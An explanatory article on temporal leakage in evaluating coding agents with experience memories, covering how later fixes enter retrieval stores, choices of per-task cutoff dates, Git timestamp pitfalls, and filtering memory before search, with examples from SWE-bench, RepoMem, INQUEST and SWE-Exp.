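# Temporal leakage in evaluating coding agents that learn from repository history, and how to restrict retrieval to earlier material

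## Why an agent with a memory of past fixes can see the answer to its test

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model works on a software project by reading and editing files, running the project's tests and trying again. Some coding agents also have an experience memory, a searchable store of past bug reports, fixes and attempts (or lessons drawn from them), which they consult before tackling a new bug. Researchers mostly test such agents on bugs that developers fixed years ago, because they can check the agent's work against the known fix. But a memory gathered recently can contain that fix, and then the agent's score partly measures its ability to look up the answer. This is a form of temporal leakage, which occurs when an agent gets information from after the moment at which its test task takes place.

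### From a bug report to a test

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes a date, a short message from its author and the exact lines added and removed. Users and developers report bugs or request features by filing issues in the project's public tracker, often on the website GitHub. To fix a bug, someone writes a change and submits it as a pull request (PR), a proposal that other developers discuss and then either merge into the project or close.

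For example, in one issue reported to Django, a Python web framework, the login code queried the database even when the username was missing. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. In a benchmark, those two lines are the gold patch, which is the developers' actual fix for the test issue. The base commit is the version of the code that the agent receives, normally the one just before the fix.

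In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned thousands of such histories into tests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

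For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the code at the base commit, and has to produce a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before the patch and checks that nothing else has broken. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which it passes both sets. Much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. The average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 non-test files, and the average gold patch changes 1.7 of them.

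Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair, with vague issue texts or tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each task, and that the screening removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, and much of the research on memory reports results on it. It no longer measures the strongest models well. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score, partly because the leading models' training data had included some of the fixes.

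When Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks, they included comments on an issue only up to the first commit of the pull request, to keep discussion of the solution out of the text the agent reads. This cutoff protects only the text that comes with the benchmark, so a researcher who attaches a memory to the agent has to guard against leaks in that memory separately.

### What a memory adds

An agent without a memory carries over nothing about a project from one issue to the next. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 133 studies and finds that systems increasingly draw on a repository's history and on earlier repair experience. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RepoMem, which is built on an existing agent called LocAgent. Both systems work out which files need to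 change, a task called localization. LocAgent does this by following the links between files, classes and functions, and RepoMem adds tools for looking up the repository's history.

The most important of these is a commit search. For each test issue, Wang and colleagues stored the 7,000 commits before the base commit, along with the issues linked to them. The tool ranks these commits by how well their messages match the agent's query, using BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives most weight to rare words that the query and the message share. It returns a list of messages, each with the names of the files that the commit edited. In the paper's example, the query is about a database constraint in Django that users could not remove, and two of the first three results are earlier fixes to the same file, `schema.py`, which is a strong hint about where to look.

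When a result seems promising, the agent can open it in a commit viewer, which shows the full patch and, on request, the issue behind it. The last part of RepoMem's memory is a set of summaries of the 200 files that developers edited most often. A language model describes what each file does, and the agent can search the descriptions or open one by file name. The idea is that bugs cluster in frequently edited files. In Django, the top 200 included 83.1% of the files that had to be changed to fix the test issues.

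Wang and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, the share of tasks on which the agent's first five files include every file that the gold patch changed. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 71.6% for LocAgent to 76.5% for RepoMem. Accuracy was 74.3% with only the commit tools and 72.8% with only the summaries. On 130 tasks from SWE-bench-Live, a more recent benchmark, it rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a gain of about four tasks. When the researchers gave the file lists to a separate program that writes patches, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 37.0% to 40.4%.

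The gains were uneven. Top-5 accuracy rose by 7.4 points on Django, which supplies almost half of the tasks, and did not change on Astropy. It fell by 13.1 points on the group of repositories with fewer than 10,000 commits. Wang and colleagues suspect that a short history yields mostly irrelevant results, which then distract the agent. That group has only 46 tasks, so the fall amounts to six tasks, and I would not rely on the exact figure. Still, it suggests that a published gain from memory is what remains after subtracting some harm.

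These results all come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and memory may no longer help most with finding the right file. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looked at 68 tasks that an agent had failed three times in a row without memory. The agent was already finding 74.22% of the right files, and only 2 of 18 memory configurations improved on that. But all 18 raised its score on the tests that should go from failing to passing after a correct fix. That score was 18.10% without memory and between 23.15% and 28.57% with it. If memory now helps mainly with the edit itself, a stored copy of the real edit is about the most useful thing a memory could contain.

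### How later material gets in

The idea of leakage is older than coding agents. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, identify temporal leakage as a distinct kind, in which a model learns from data "from the future". They also list a 2018 review that found leakage in 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

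Their definition concerns the data used to train a model. It needs adapting for an agent with a memory, which can leak without any training by reading later material during the test. Each test task has a cutoff, and the agent must not see information from after it. Temporal leakage occurs when the agent has access to such information during the task.

Leakage arises easily because every bug in the benchmark has already been fixed, as it must be for a gold patch to exist. Suppose a user filed the test issue in March 2019 and the developers merged a fix in May. Anyone who downloads the project's history today gets the issue and everything before it, but also the fix, the discussion of the fix, the release notes that mention it and any later repairs to the same lines. The same holds for all 500 tasks, each with its own date. A memory built from today's download therefore contains material from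 before and after every test date, and because nothing in the download marks the boundary, somebody has to set it for each task.

The answer can remain in the memory even after the test issue is deleted, because the same fix may be stored under another issue. OpenAI describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which one pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The task quotes only one of those issues. A memory organized by issue could also hold the gold patch under the other two issue numbers, and a filter that checks only for the test issue's number would not remove those copies.

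Even a handful of leaked entries (single items in the memory) among thousands of harmless ones can reveal the answer, because these memories retrieve by similarity, and the entry most similar to a bug is very often the record of that same bug being fixed. Random retrieval would mostly miss the leaked entries. The instructions for RepoMem's commit search, for example, suggest that the agent enter "a hypothetical commit message", a guess at how the author of the fix would have described it. If the real fix were in the store, its message would be close to an ideal match. Wang and colleagues keep it out by storing only commits from before the issue and by removing past issues whose text overlaps with the test issue.

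There is some evidence that this kind of search works well. The smaller version of the benchmark introduced in *SWE Context Bench* (2026) has 99 tasks and a pool of 300 stored attempts at other bugs. *REM* (2026) explains that a label marks the stored attempt related to each task. In the original comparison, the memory system that most often ranked the labelled attempt first did so 55.56% of the time, while a random pick would be right about once in 300 tries. A record of the test bug itself should be even easier to find than an attempt at a related bug, because it shares more words with the query.

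Rewriting the entries does not obviously help either. *MemGovern* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turned GitHub histories into 135,000 short "experience cards". It deliberately removed project-specific names from the searchable part of each card, leaving a summary of the problem and signs such as the type of error, which makes the cards useful across projects. If a store like this held a card made from the test issue, the card would still match on symptoms, and its other half would contain the cause and the repair strategy.

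### What a few leaked answers are worth

Leakage does not have to be common to matter. Let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the agent receives a revealing later entry, $p$ its success rate on those tasks without the entry, and $q$ its success rate with it. The score then rises by

$$f \times (q - p).$$

In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, the memory returns something that reveals the fix on 40 of them (8%). The agent would solve 16 of those 40 tasks (40%) without the memory, but solves 36 (90%) with it. The 20 extra tasks raise its overall score by 4 percentage points, even though the memory has no effect on the other 460 tasks.

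Four points is about the whole gain that many papers report from memory. RepoMem raised the resolve rate by 3.4 points. MemGovern reports an average gain of 4.65 points across models, although the eight models in its results table average 5.1. *MemGuard* (2026) compares its memory with a rival system, ReasoningBank, on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gives five models a past experience that had already helped a different model on the same task. *Memorix* (2026) prepares its memory in advance and uses the 99 tasks described above.

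| Study | Comparison | Tasks | Gain in resolve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RepoMem | LocAgent without the memory | 500 | 3.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, MemGovern | same agent without memory, eight models | 500 | 2.4 to 9.4 |
| *MemGuard* | another memory system | 2,294 | 2.96 |
| *VibeMemBench* | same agent without memory, five models | 111 | 0.0 to 4.5 |
| *Memorix* | same agent without memory | 99 | 20.2 |

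A modest leak would be large enough to produce most of these gains, though this doesn't show that any of them came from leakage. The 20-point gain in *Memorix* is harder to explain by leakage, because at the invented success rates above, the leak would have to affect 40% of the tasks. A large gain is also less surprising in *Memorix* because its benchmark supplies a related past attempt for every task.

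*VibeMemBench* ran every task four times under each condition, and the 95% interval around the gain from memory still included zero for all five models. The real effect of a useful memory can therefore be small enough to be hard to detect, and a leak that adds 4 points looks the same as a real gain. Extra runs will not separate the two. They reduce random error, but the leaked entry appears in every run, so they give a more precise estimate of a gain that still includes the leak.

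The pattern of gains across models doesn't settle the matter either. In the formula, a leak is worth more to a weak model, which has more left to gain. If $q$ stays at 90%, an agent that would have solved 80% of the affected tasks anyway picks up only 0.8 points from the same leak. But a perfectly legitimate memory could easily favour weak models too. In the MemGovern results the three strongest models gained 2.4 to 3.2 points and three weaker ones gained 8.0 to 9.4, which is what one might expect to see in either case. (The weakest model of all gained just 3.2, so the pattern isn't even a tidy one.)

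Leakage also distorts comparisons between two memory systems that search the same contaminated store. The system with the better search is more likely to find the leaked fix, so leakage raises its score more. It may well be the better system, but the size of its lead is weak evidence of how it would perform on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### What the agent may see

That last case is the one that people who build these agents care about. A deployed agent works on open issues and has only the project's history up to that day. For a test score to support a claim about such an agent, the test must limit the agent on each task to what a deployed agent would have had at the time. An admissible entry is one that the evaluation's rules allow the agent to see on a given task.

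This standard allows lookup. If developers fixed an almost identical bug a week before the test issue appeared, the agent may find that fix and copy the idea, since a real agent could have done so and this is a large part of what a memory is for. The standard excludes all material from after the cutoff, even a comment from the next day that looks useless, because it is hard for an evaluator to guess what a language model could learn from it.

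The limit applies to everything the agent can reach, including its working copy of the repository and any web access. Whether the limit is needed depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to show how well an agent finds existing fixes for people stuck on an old version of some software, the later material belongs in the memory, and the result should be called a lookup score.

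## Choosing the cutoff date for each test issue

When a benchmark reuses an old bug, the agent has no real start date, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff date for each task. The cutoff determines which past fixes the agent can look up, and researchers have chosen it in different ways.

Suppose a user opens the test issue on 1 March, a developer opens a pull request with a fix on 10 March, and a maintainer merges it on 20 March. The benchmark's base commit is the last commit to reach the main branch before that merge, dated 18 March. An evaluator could defend 1 March, 10 March or 18 March as the cutoff, or could pick one date for the whole repository regardless of this issue.

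### What speaks for each cutoff

Nobody could have given the agent the task before the issue was created, and nothing written before then can be a reply to the report. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) use the issue's creation time as the cutoff in *INQUEST*. Their agent has to find the faulty files from a bug report, partly by consulting a memory of similar past issues and the files that their fixes changed. The memory includes only issues that the project had resolved before the user filed the new report. An older study, *Better Predictors for Issue Lifetime* (2017), also predicts how long issues will stay open using only information that exists when a user creates the issue.

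The drawback is a mismatch between the memory and the code. Sehgal and colleagues give the agent the code from just before the fix, which differs from the code at the time of the report "by whatever landed in between". In the example, the agent would work on code from 18 March with a memory that ends on 1 March. If somebody rewrote the relevant function on 12 March, the agent would see the new function but find no record of why it changed. The evaluator could supply the code from 1 March instead, but the developers' tests, written for the later version, might not run on the earlier code. The mismatch matters less when the aim is to measure a memory, because the no-memory baseline works on the same later code and gets the same help from it.

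*MemDev-Bench* sets the cutoff for each test bug at the time the pull request that fixes it was created. The agent first builds up its memory by working through earlier pull requests from the same repository, all of which must have been merged, or closed without merging, before the cutoff. In the example, the agent may therefore learn from any pull request that was merged or closed before 10 March, the day the fix became public.

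But people often work out the cause of a bug before anyone opens a pull request. A comment of 8 March that names the faulty line would pass this test. MemDev-Bench has little exposure to this problem because its memory holds the agent's own attempts at older tasks, not the discussion of the test issue. A memory that stores comments would be more exposed, and a slightly safer cutoff for it is the first commit of the pull request, where SWE-bench cuts off issue comments, because developers normally write at least part of a change before they propose it.

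The base commit is the most convenient cutoff because the benchmark supplies it and the memory then ends exactly where the code does. In the example, though, this cutoff includes eight days of work done after the fix became public. During those days, a reviewer may have asked for a preparatory change, or a developer may have fixed the same mistake in a neighbouring file. Either change could be merged before the base commit and reveal much of the answer.

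*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two cutoffs because it has two kinds of task. In 631 cases, the agent reads a report that something has stopped working and searches the project's history for the commit that broke it. The researchers end that history at a commit they derive from the report. In the other 1,030 cases, the agent reads an issue and predicts which automated workflows the requested change would set off. It gets the files as they stood at the base commit, without any Git history. Leaving out the history prevents leakage through it, but this isn't an option when testing an agent's memory of that history.

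Using a single date for the whole repository takes the least work, since the evaluator builds the memory only once. *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) describes a test of this kind for a program that sorts issues into bugs and other requests. The researchers trained the program on all the data before a fixed date and tested it on the data after that date. This is safe as long as every test issue is newer than the date. However, the memory becomes increasingly out of date, so an agent working on an issue filed three years after the date can't use anything from those three years. If the date is later than some of the test issues, as it is when someone simply downloads the project today, it doesn't protect those issues from leakage.

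### One bug under each rule

The table adds four entries to the example: a fix merged on 10 February, an issue opened on 20 February and fixed on 5 March, an unrelated commit that reached the main branch on 12 March, and a follow-up on 1 April that repairs a mistake in the test fix. The test fix has its own column. The single-date rule appears twice, once with a date before the test issue and once with a date after it.

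| Cutoff | Fix of 10 February | Issue of 20 February, fixed 5 March | Commit of 12 March | Test fix of 20 March | Follow-up of 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date for the repository, 1 January | no | no | no | no | no |
| Issue creation, 1 March | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Pull request creation, 10 March | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Base commit, 18 March | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
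| One date for the repository, 30 June | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The follow-up change is nearly as revealing as the test fix, because the lines it removes would show the agent part of the gold patch. An evaluator who downloads the project in June and deletes only the test fix would leave much of the answer available to the agent.

Wang and colleagues give two different rules for RepoMem, the commit memory described earlier. In section 3.1, on the design, they say the memory contains only commits from before the issue. In section 4.1, on the experiments, they say it contains the 7,000 commits before the issue's base commit. In the example, the first rule admits one of the five entries and the second admits three. Both statements could be true if the researchers took the 7,000 commits and then dropped any that came after the issue. Alternatively, they may have written "prior to the issue"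 loosely and meant prior to the fix.

The difference is a small number of commits. Django had about 29,200 commits by the time of the average test issue, or roughly five a day since its release in 2005, so the 17 days between 1 March and 18 March would add only about 90 commits to a store of 7,000. But these commits are the closest in time to the bug, and one revealing match is enough to cause leakage. RepoMem's filter on overlapping issue text would catch some of the revealing commits. I don't think this casts much doubt on the RepoMem results, but another team could follow the paper carefully and still build a different memory.

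### Which date of an entry to compare

The second entry in the table counts as new on 5 March. A filter on creation dates would use 20 February instead and admit the entry under the 1 March cutoff, along with a fix that nobody had written by then. This mistake is easy to make because the creation date is an issue's most obvious date.

The date to compare is the entry's availability time, the earliest moment at which everything in it existed. If an entry $e$ has parts (such as the report, the comments and the patch) that came into existence at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its availability time is

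$$a(e) = \max(t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

and the entry is admissible on a task with cutoff $c$ only if $a(e) < c$. A summary that a language model writes from several sources takes the latest date among those sources. The evaluator doesn't always have to discard an entry that fails. On 1 March the second entry was an open issue with a description and perhaps some comments, and a real agent could have read those, so the evaluator can keep that much and cut the rest.

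Sehgal and colleagues use the time when the project resolved an issue, which usually approximates the availability time well. It can fail when a fix takes several commits. Their memory accepts issues with up to ten fix commits and records the files those commits changed. If the project marked an issue as resolved in February and then committed a second part of the fix in April, the entry would pass a March cutoff despite listing files changed in April. This is probably uncommon, since 85% of the test issues in their benchmark have a single fix commit, but also comparing the date of the last commit with the cutoff would prevent it.

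Issue text is harder to date than a patch because people keep changing it. According to *Mining Issue Trackers* (2024), "anything can change after the creation of an issue", and the status and comments change most. *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories* (2022) covers 2.7 million Jira issues with 32 million recorded changes, about 12 per issue, and 9 million comments. Jira, an issue tracker, stores the old and new value of each field with the time of the change, so an evaluator can rebuild an issue as it stood on a given date. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of edited text, but an ordinary download returns only the current version.

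Even the fix of 10 February, which every cutoff from 1 March onwards admits, may therefore contain later material. Suppose this fix caused the test bug. On 21 March someone might comment that it broke the login page and name the change that repaired it. GitHub also adds a link to the page of an issue or pull request whenever a later one mentions it. The link shows the later one's title, and a title such as "Stop early when the username is missing" is enough to give away the answer. Comments and links have their own dates, so the evaluator can remove the late ones and keep the fix.

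The test issue needs the same treatment. A reporter may edit the description weeks later to add the cause of the bug, and a benchmark that collects the text after that will include the addition. Sehgal and colleagues mention this as a known weakness of benchmarks built from pull requests, which can include solution text from the issue's discussion.

### Dates in Git

Each Git commit has an author date and a committer date. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the change and the committer as the person who last applied it. If a contributor writes a patch on 25 February and a maintainer applies it on 5 March, the author date falls before a 1 March cutoff, although the patch was not yet part of the project.

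Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, recommend the committer date for most purposes. Git updates this date when someone amends a commit, copies it to another branch, or rebases it (replays it on top of a newer version of the code). These updates make old work look newer than it is, so the memory may lose some legitimate entries but does not gain later ones. They also make the dates unreliable as a record of what happened. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) studied projects that had started as copies of another project and took over its patches by rebasing, and concluded that their commit histories could not show accurately when a patch had arrived.

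Git makes the author date and the committer date easy to confuse. `git log` prints the author date, but its `--before` option filters on the committer date, so someone who checks the filtered list by eye isn't looking at the dates Git compared. O'Reilly's *Viewing History* notes that there is no similarly simple way to filter on the author date.

The committer date can also be too early, which is the more dangerous error. A developer may commit a change to a separate branch weeks before the project merges it, and an ordinary merge doesn't change the date. In the example, suppose the developer committed the fix on 10 March and the project merged it on 20 March. Anyone who downloads the main branch today and asks for commits before 18 March will get the test fix, because its committer date is 10 March. Some developers commit the fix first and file the issue afterwards for the record, so even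 a cutoff at the issue's creation date would let the fix through.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), a study of productivity in open-source projects, describes how the same effect can cause researchers to miss relevant commits if they collect a project's history too soon after the study period ends. Some of those commits are still waiting in open pull requests, so the set of main-branch commits dated before 1 March keeps growing after 1 March.

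The remedy is to use commit order instead of dates. Each commit records its parents, the commits it builds on. An evaluator who starts at the base commit and follows the parents back will never reach a change that the project merged later, whatever its date. Flint and colleagues suggest relying on this order when an analysis doesn't need actual dates. If the cutoff is when the issue was created, the evaluator first has to find the last state of the main branch before 1 March, and can then follow the parents back from there.

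Finding that state requires merge times. GitHub records one for each pull request merged through the site, but Flint and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many merged pull requests have no such record. For instance, a maintainer may apply the patch by hand and then close the pull request. The MemDev-Bench rule handles these cases fairly well because it uses the closing date when no merge time is recorded.

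Clearly wrong timestamps are a smaller concern. Flint and colleagues checked 5.4 million commits from about 100,000 Python projects and found 12,275 (0.2%) with timestamps earlier than their parents'. The median discrepancy was about 11 hours, and three quarters were within a day, which suggests wrong clocks or time zones. Only 86 of these commits came from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, and the repositories in SWE-bench are popular, although Scrapy, a web-scraping tool with more than 41,000 stars, still had 17. Dropping entries from the last day before the cutoff would cover most errors of this size with almost no downside.

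Users can also set both dates by hand, as Git's *Date Formats* shows, and one Git option copies the author date over the committer date. Haugsbakk's *doc: warn against --committer-date-is-author-date* added a warning to the manual that this option can put a history's timestamps out of order. The filter should compare the number of seconds that Git stores, not the printed dates, because 11:30 p.m. on 28 February in California is already 1 March in London.

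### What the developers could see

A cutoff of 1 March can seem unfair to the agent because the developer who wrote the fix could read everything up to 10 March, including the earlier fix of 5 March, while the agent has to pass the same tests with less information. If a study compares agents with human developers, this is a good reason to move the cutoff to the pull request's creation date.

I find this argument less convincing when the question is whether a memory helps a deployed agent. Such an agent may start work minutes after a user files the issue, when nobody knows how long a fix will take and the agent can't see what the project will do in the meantime. The material added between the filing and the fix also differs from ordinary history, since some of it exists only because of the test issue. People reply with a diagnosis, report the same bug again or try a partial fix. The developer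 could use all this material, but may also have written much of it as part of fixing the bug.

Later material can account for a system's whole advantage. Sehgal and colleagues cite a replication of ABLoTS, an older system for finding the files behind a bug. The replication found that the reported advantage of ABLoTS came from history that post-dated the bug reports.

A stricter cutoff leaves less material to retrieve. Compared with having no time limit, the time rule in INQUEST removes 63% of the votes that past issues cast for candidate files. Most of the loss probably comes from issues that the project resolved long after the test fix, which a cutoff at the pull request or the base commit would also remove. Choosing 1 March over 10 March further excludes only what the project finished in those nine days.

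Cutting off an agent's memory at the issue's creation date excludes much more history when the issue stays open for a long time. *Mining Issue Trackers* includes one issue that was still open after more than four years. If developers fixed such an issue and it became a test task, the memory would be over four years older than the code, and many of the files it mentions might have moved or disappeared. A team that uses an agent to work through its backlog would give it the history up to the day it starts, so a later cutoff is more realistic for these tasks. It would help to report how long each test issue stayed open and to show the results for long-open issues separately.

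For most purposes, I would set the cutoff at the time the issue was created, or at the first commit of the fix if that came earlier. The evaluator can then repeat the run with the cutoff at the time the pull request was created, and publish both scores. If the gain from memory is about the same in both runs, the choice of cutoff made little difference. If the gain is much larger with the later cutoff, someone should read the entries the agent retrieved from between the two dates, because you can't tell from the scores alone whether they were useful history or pieces of the answer.

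## Filtering the memory so that only earlier material can be retrieved

Once each task has a cutoff, the evaluator can filter the memory. An entry $e$ is admissible on a task with cutoff $c$ if

$$a(e) < c \quad \text{and} \quad e \text{ passes the identity checks.}$$

Here $a(e)$ is the availability time, the latest date of anything in the entry. The identity checks compare issue numbers, fix commits and the tracker's duplicate links to find records of the test bug itself. The date check alone isn't enough, because some dates are wrong and because developers may have worked on the same bug before the cutoff. For example, an agent working on a pytest task used a MemGovern card that *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) traces to an earlier pull request, which the benchmark's fix had superseded. Evaluators decide separately how many of these earlier attempts to remove.

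In pseudocode, the whole filter is short:

```
retrieve(query, task, k):
    allowed = empty list
    for each entry in memory:
        a = latest time among all sources of the entry
            (infinity if any source has no known time)
        if a < task.cutoff and not same_bug(entry, task):
            add entry to allowed
    return the k entries in allowed that best match query
```

An entry with an undated source is excluded. Dates must be strictly earlier than the cutoff, not equal to it. If the cutoff is the moment when a developer opened the test pull request, that pull request's creation time equals the cutoff, and a rule of "no later than the cutoff" would admit its title and description.

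Taking the latest time matters most when a language model has distilled an entry from several sources. *MemDev-Bench* follows an agent that adds an option to some existing methods, breaks their default behaviour, sees a test fail and corrects the mistake. A memory system may merge several of these events into one lesson. These events are close together in time, but a system can also merge a lesson from January with one from June. The merged lesson then dates from June, even if the system treats the merge as an update and keeps the January timestamp.

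An evaluator can test the filter by planting a fake entry that contains the text of the test issue and is dated one second after the cutoff. No search should return it. A second copy, dated one second before the cutoff and exempt from the identity checks, should appear at or near the top of the results when the evaluator searches for that text.

### Why the filter has to run before the search

Deleting later entries after the memory has returned its five best matches can leave the agent with too few. The best matches for a bug are likely to include its own fix, follow-up repairs and other reports of the same fault, which are mostly later. If four of the five are too late, the agent gets one entry, even though several useful earlier ones may have ranked just below the top five. A deployed agent would have received five, so the test underestimates how useful the memory is.

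Filtering late can also cause a leak. Some systems pass the top results to a language model, which rewrites them as advice for the current issue. If the filter runs after this step, the advice may already draw on later entries.

Many memory systems search by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. According to *Revisiting Filtered ANN Benchmarks* (2026), filtering before the search guarantees that no match is missed, but often requires comparing the query with every remaining item. Filtering after the search is faster, but the system has to fetch extra results without knowing how many will pass the filter. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how Milvus, a database for embeddings, doubles the number of results it fetches until enough of them pass.

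An evaluator who adds a date condition to a query can't assume that the software applies it before searching. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that, of two widely used tools, FAISS filters before the search and pgvector filters after it. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) points out that filtering afterwards works worst when few items pass the filter, because the search may not return enough valid ones. In a memory of project history, few items pass for the oldest test issues, because nearly everything is later than the cutoff.

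In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Chronos, a memory of merged pull requests. It fetches the 50 nearest pull requests, removes those from other repositories or from after the cutoff, and keeps up to five. They acknowledge that fewer than five may remain even when the index holds more that would qualify. If 95% of the similar pull requests came after the cutoff, only two or three of the 50 would remain.

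Speed is a weak reason to accept this, because the projects in Sehgal and colleagues' INQUEST benchmark average about 6,400 past issues each, and an ordinary computer can compare a query with that many in a fraction of a second.

### INQUEST's four rules

INQUEST has the most explicit filter of the systems discussed here. Sehgal and colleagues collected 38,001 bug reports from 27 projects and a memory of 172,331 resolved issues. For each report, a keyword search finds the 20 most similar admissible issues, and each issue gives points to the files that its fix changed. The most similar issue gives each file one point, the next gives half a point, the next a third, and so on.

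A past issue gets no vote if any of these is true:

- It is the test issue itself.
- The tracker marks it as a duplicate of the test issue, directly or through other duplicates.
- It shares a fix commit with the test issue.
- The project resolved it after the user filed the test issue.

If every date were right, the date rule would make the first rule unnecessary, since a project can't resolve an issue before it is filed. The date rule would also exclude most issues that share a fix commit with the test issue. These identity checks are still useful because they don't depend on the tracker's dates. For example, they would exclude an issue that was marked as resolved in February but whose fix was finished in April, in the same commit that fixed the test issue. The duplicate rule differs because it can remove an issue that the project really had resolved before the cutoff.

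The date rule alone removes the 63% of votes mentioned earlier. Sehgal and colleagues accept this loss because the remaining signal is what "a deployed system would truly have had".

They also admit to a leak that the rules don't close. The keyword search uses BM25, which gives rare words more weight, and it counts how rare each word is across the entire memory, including the excluded issues. In a common version of the formula, a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ entries has the weight

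$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right).$$

Suppose a setting's name appears in 2 of the 2,000 issues from before the cutoff, but the test bug later causes many complaints and the name eventually appears in 60 of 6,000 issues. Its weight is 6.7 if the evaluator counts only the earlier issues and 4.6 if all are counted. The later complaints therefore change the order of the earlier issues, although none of them can appear in the results.

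This leak is probably very small. It can't show the agent any later text, and in the example it makes the search worse because the most informative word loses weight. It is easy to avoid by counting words only in the admissible entries. Sehgal and colleagues similarly search file contents by counting words only within a small set of candidate files chosen for each report.

Another option is to search the memory by embedding. A fixed embedding model converts each entry separately, so later entries don't affect the embeddings of earlier ones. Sehgal and colleagues tried this on samples of 200 reports per project. The memory's own accuracy rose from 37.6% to 40.4% on average and improved on 22 of the 27 projects. For this memory, embedding search seems to work better as well as avoid the leak.

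### What the filtered memory was worth

The memory is one of four signals in INQUEST's search for the faulty files. The others are file names that appear in the report, words that match a file's path and words that match its contents. Each signal ranks the files, and a file's total score is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{60 + r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is its rank under signal $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that signal. In the plain version all the weights are equal. In the tuned version they depend on whether the report names any file.

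The accuracy figures below are the share of reports for which the fix changed at least one of the top five files. This is an easier test than RepoMem's, which required all the changed files. About half of the 26,544 test reports are hard, meaning that they name none of the changed files.

| Weights | Reports | Without memory | With memory | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | all | 59.7% | 67.1% | 7.4 |
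| Equal | hard | 26.4% | 41.8% | 15.4 |
| Tuned | all | 68.8% | 70.3% | 1.5 |
| Tuned | hard | 46.5% | 48.7% | 2.2 |

Hard reports are defined as those in which any file names in the text are misleading. With equal weights, these names count as much as any other signal, and the memory corrects much of the resulting error. Tuning the weights reduces that error directly, which leaves less for the memory to correct. The 2.2-point gain with tuned weights is more informative than the 15.4-point gain with equal weights, because Sehgal and colleagues tuned the version without memory in the same way.

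On its own, the memory puts a changed file in the top five for 40.2% of hard reports, so it isn't a weak signal. But it seems mostly to find files that the other signals also find.

These results come from the search component, which uses no language model. The complete INQUEST agent, which also reads the code, reaches 73.6% on hard reports. Sehgal and colleagues didn't run it without the memory, so we don't know how much of that 73.6% depends on past issues.

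Tuning the weights on the test reports could also have leaked information, so Sehgal and colleagues sorted each project's reports by the date of the fix, tuned on the earliest 30% and tested on the rest. They point out that the earliest reports have the least history behind them, so tuning on them gives the memory too little weight for later reports, and 2.2 points may be an underestimate.

The split doesn't separate the dates perfectly. An issue that stayed open for years can be in the test group even though it was filed before some of the tuning fixes existed. But there are only eight weights (four for each kind of report), each with four possible values. That allows 65,536 combinations, far too few to store the answers to thousands of reports.

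### SWE-Exp and lessons written from the answers

A memory of an agent's own attempts needs the filter just as much. *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) has an agent attempt the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and uses a language model to turn each attempt into short lessons. For each new task, it finds the ten past issues with the most similar type of error. A language model picks one of them, and another rewrites its lesson to suit the current issue.

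The lessons therefore come from the same 500 tasks that make up the test, and the prompts for lessons about how to understand a problem include the gold patch as well as the agent's attempt. One lesson from a Sphinx issue begins an explanation with "The golden patch reveals that the solution was". The lesson can be useful for a different bug, but it would give away the answer if the agent retrieved it while working on the same Sphinx issue.

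To prevent this, Chen and colleagues exclude any lesson from the same repository that is later than the test issue. They don't say which date they compare, and the filing date would be wrong. Suppose a user filed issue A in January, the developers fixed it in June, and the test issue dates from March. The lesson from issue A may describe the June patch, so the filter should remove it.

As written, the rule excludes only lessons from later issues, so it also fails to exclude the lesson from the test issue itself. Chen and colleagues almost certainly did exclude that lesson, because an agent that could read a summary of the gold patch for its own task would have gained much more than this one did.

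With DeepSeek-V3, the agent resolved 42.0% of the 500 tasks when given one lesson and 37.8% when given none. Elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 37.2%, so the gain is either 21 or 24 tasks. An earlier version of the paper excluded all lessons from the test repository, whatever their date, and reported 41.6%. Nearly all of the gain therefore remained when every lesson came from another repository.

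#### Later fixes in other repositories

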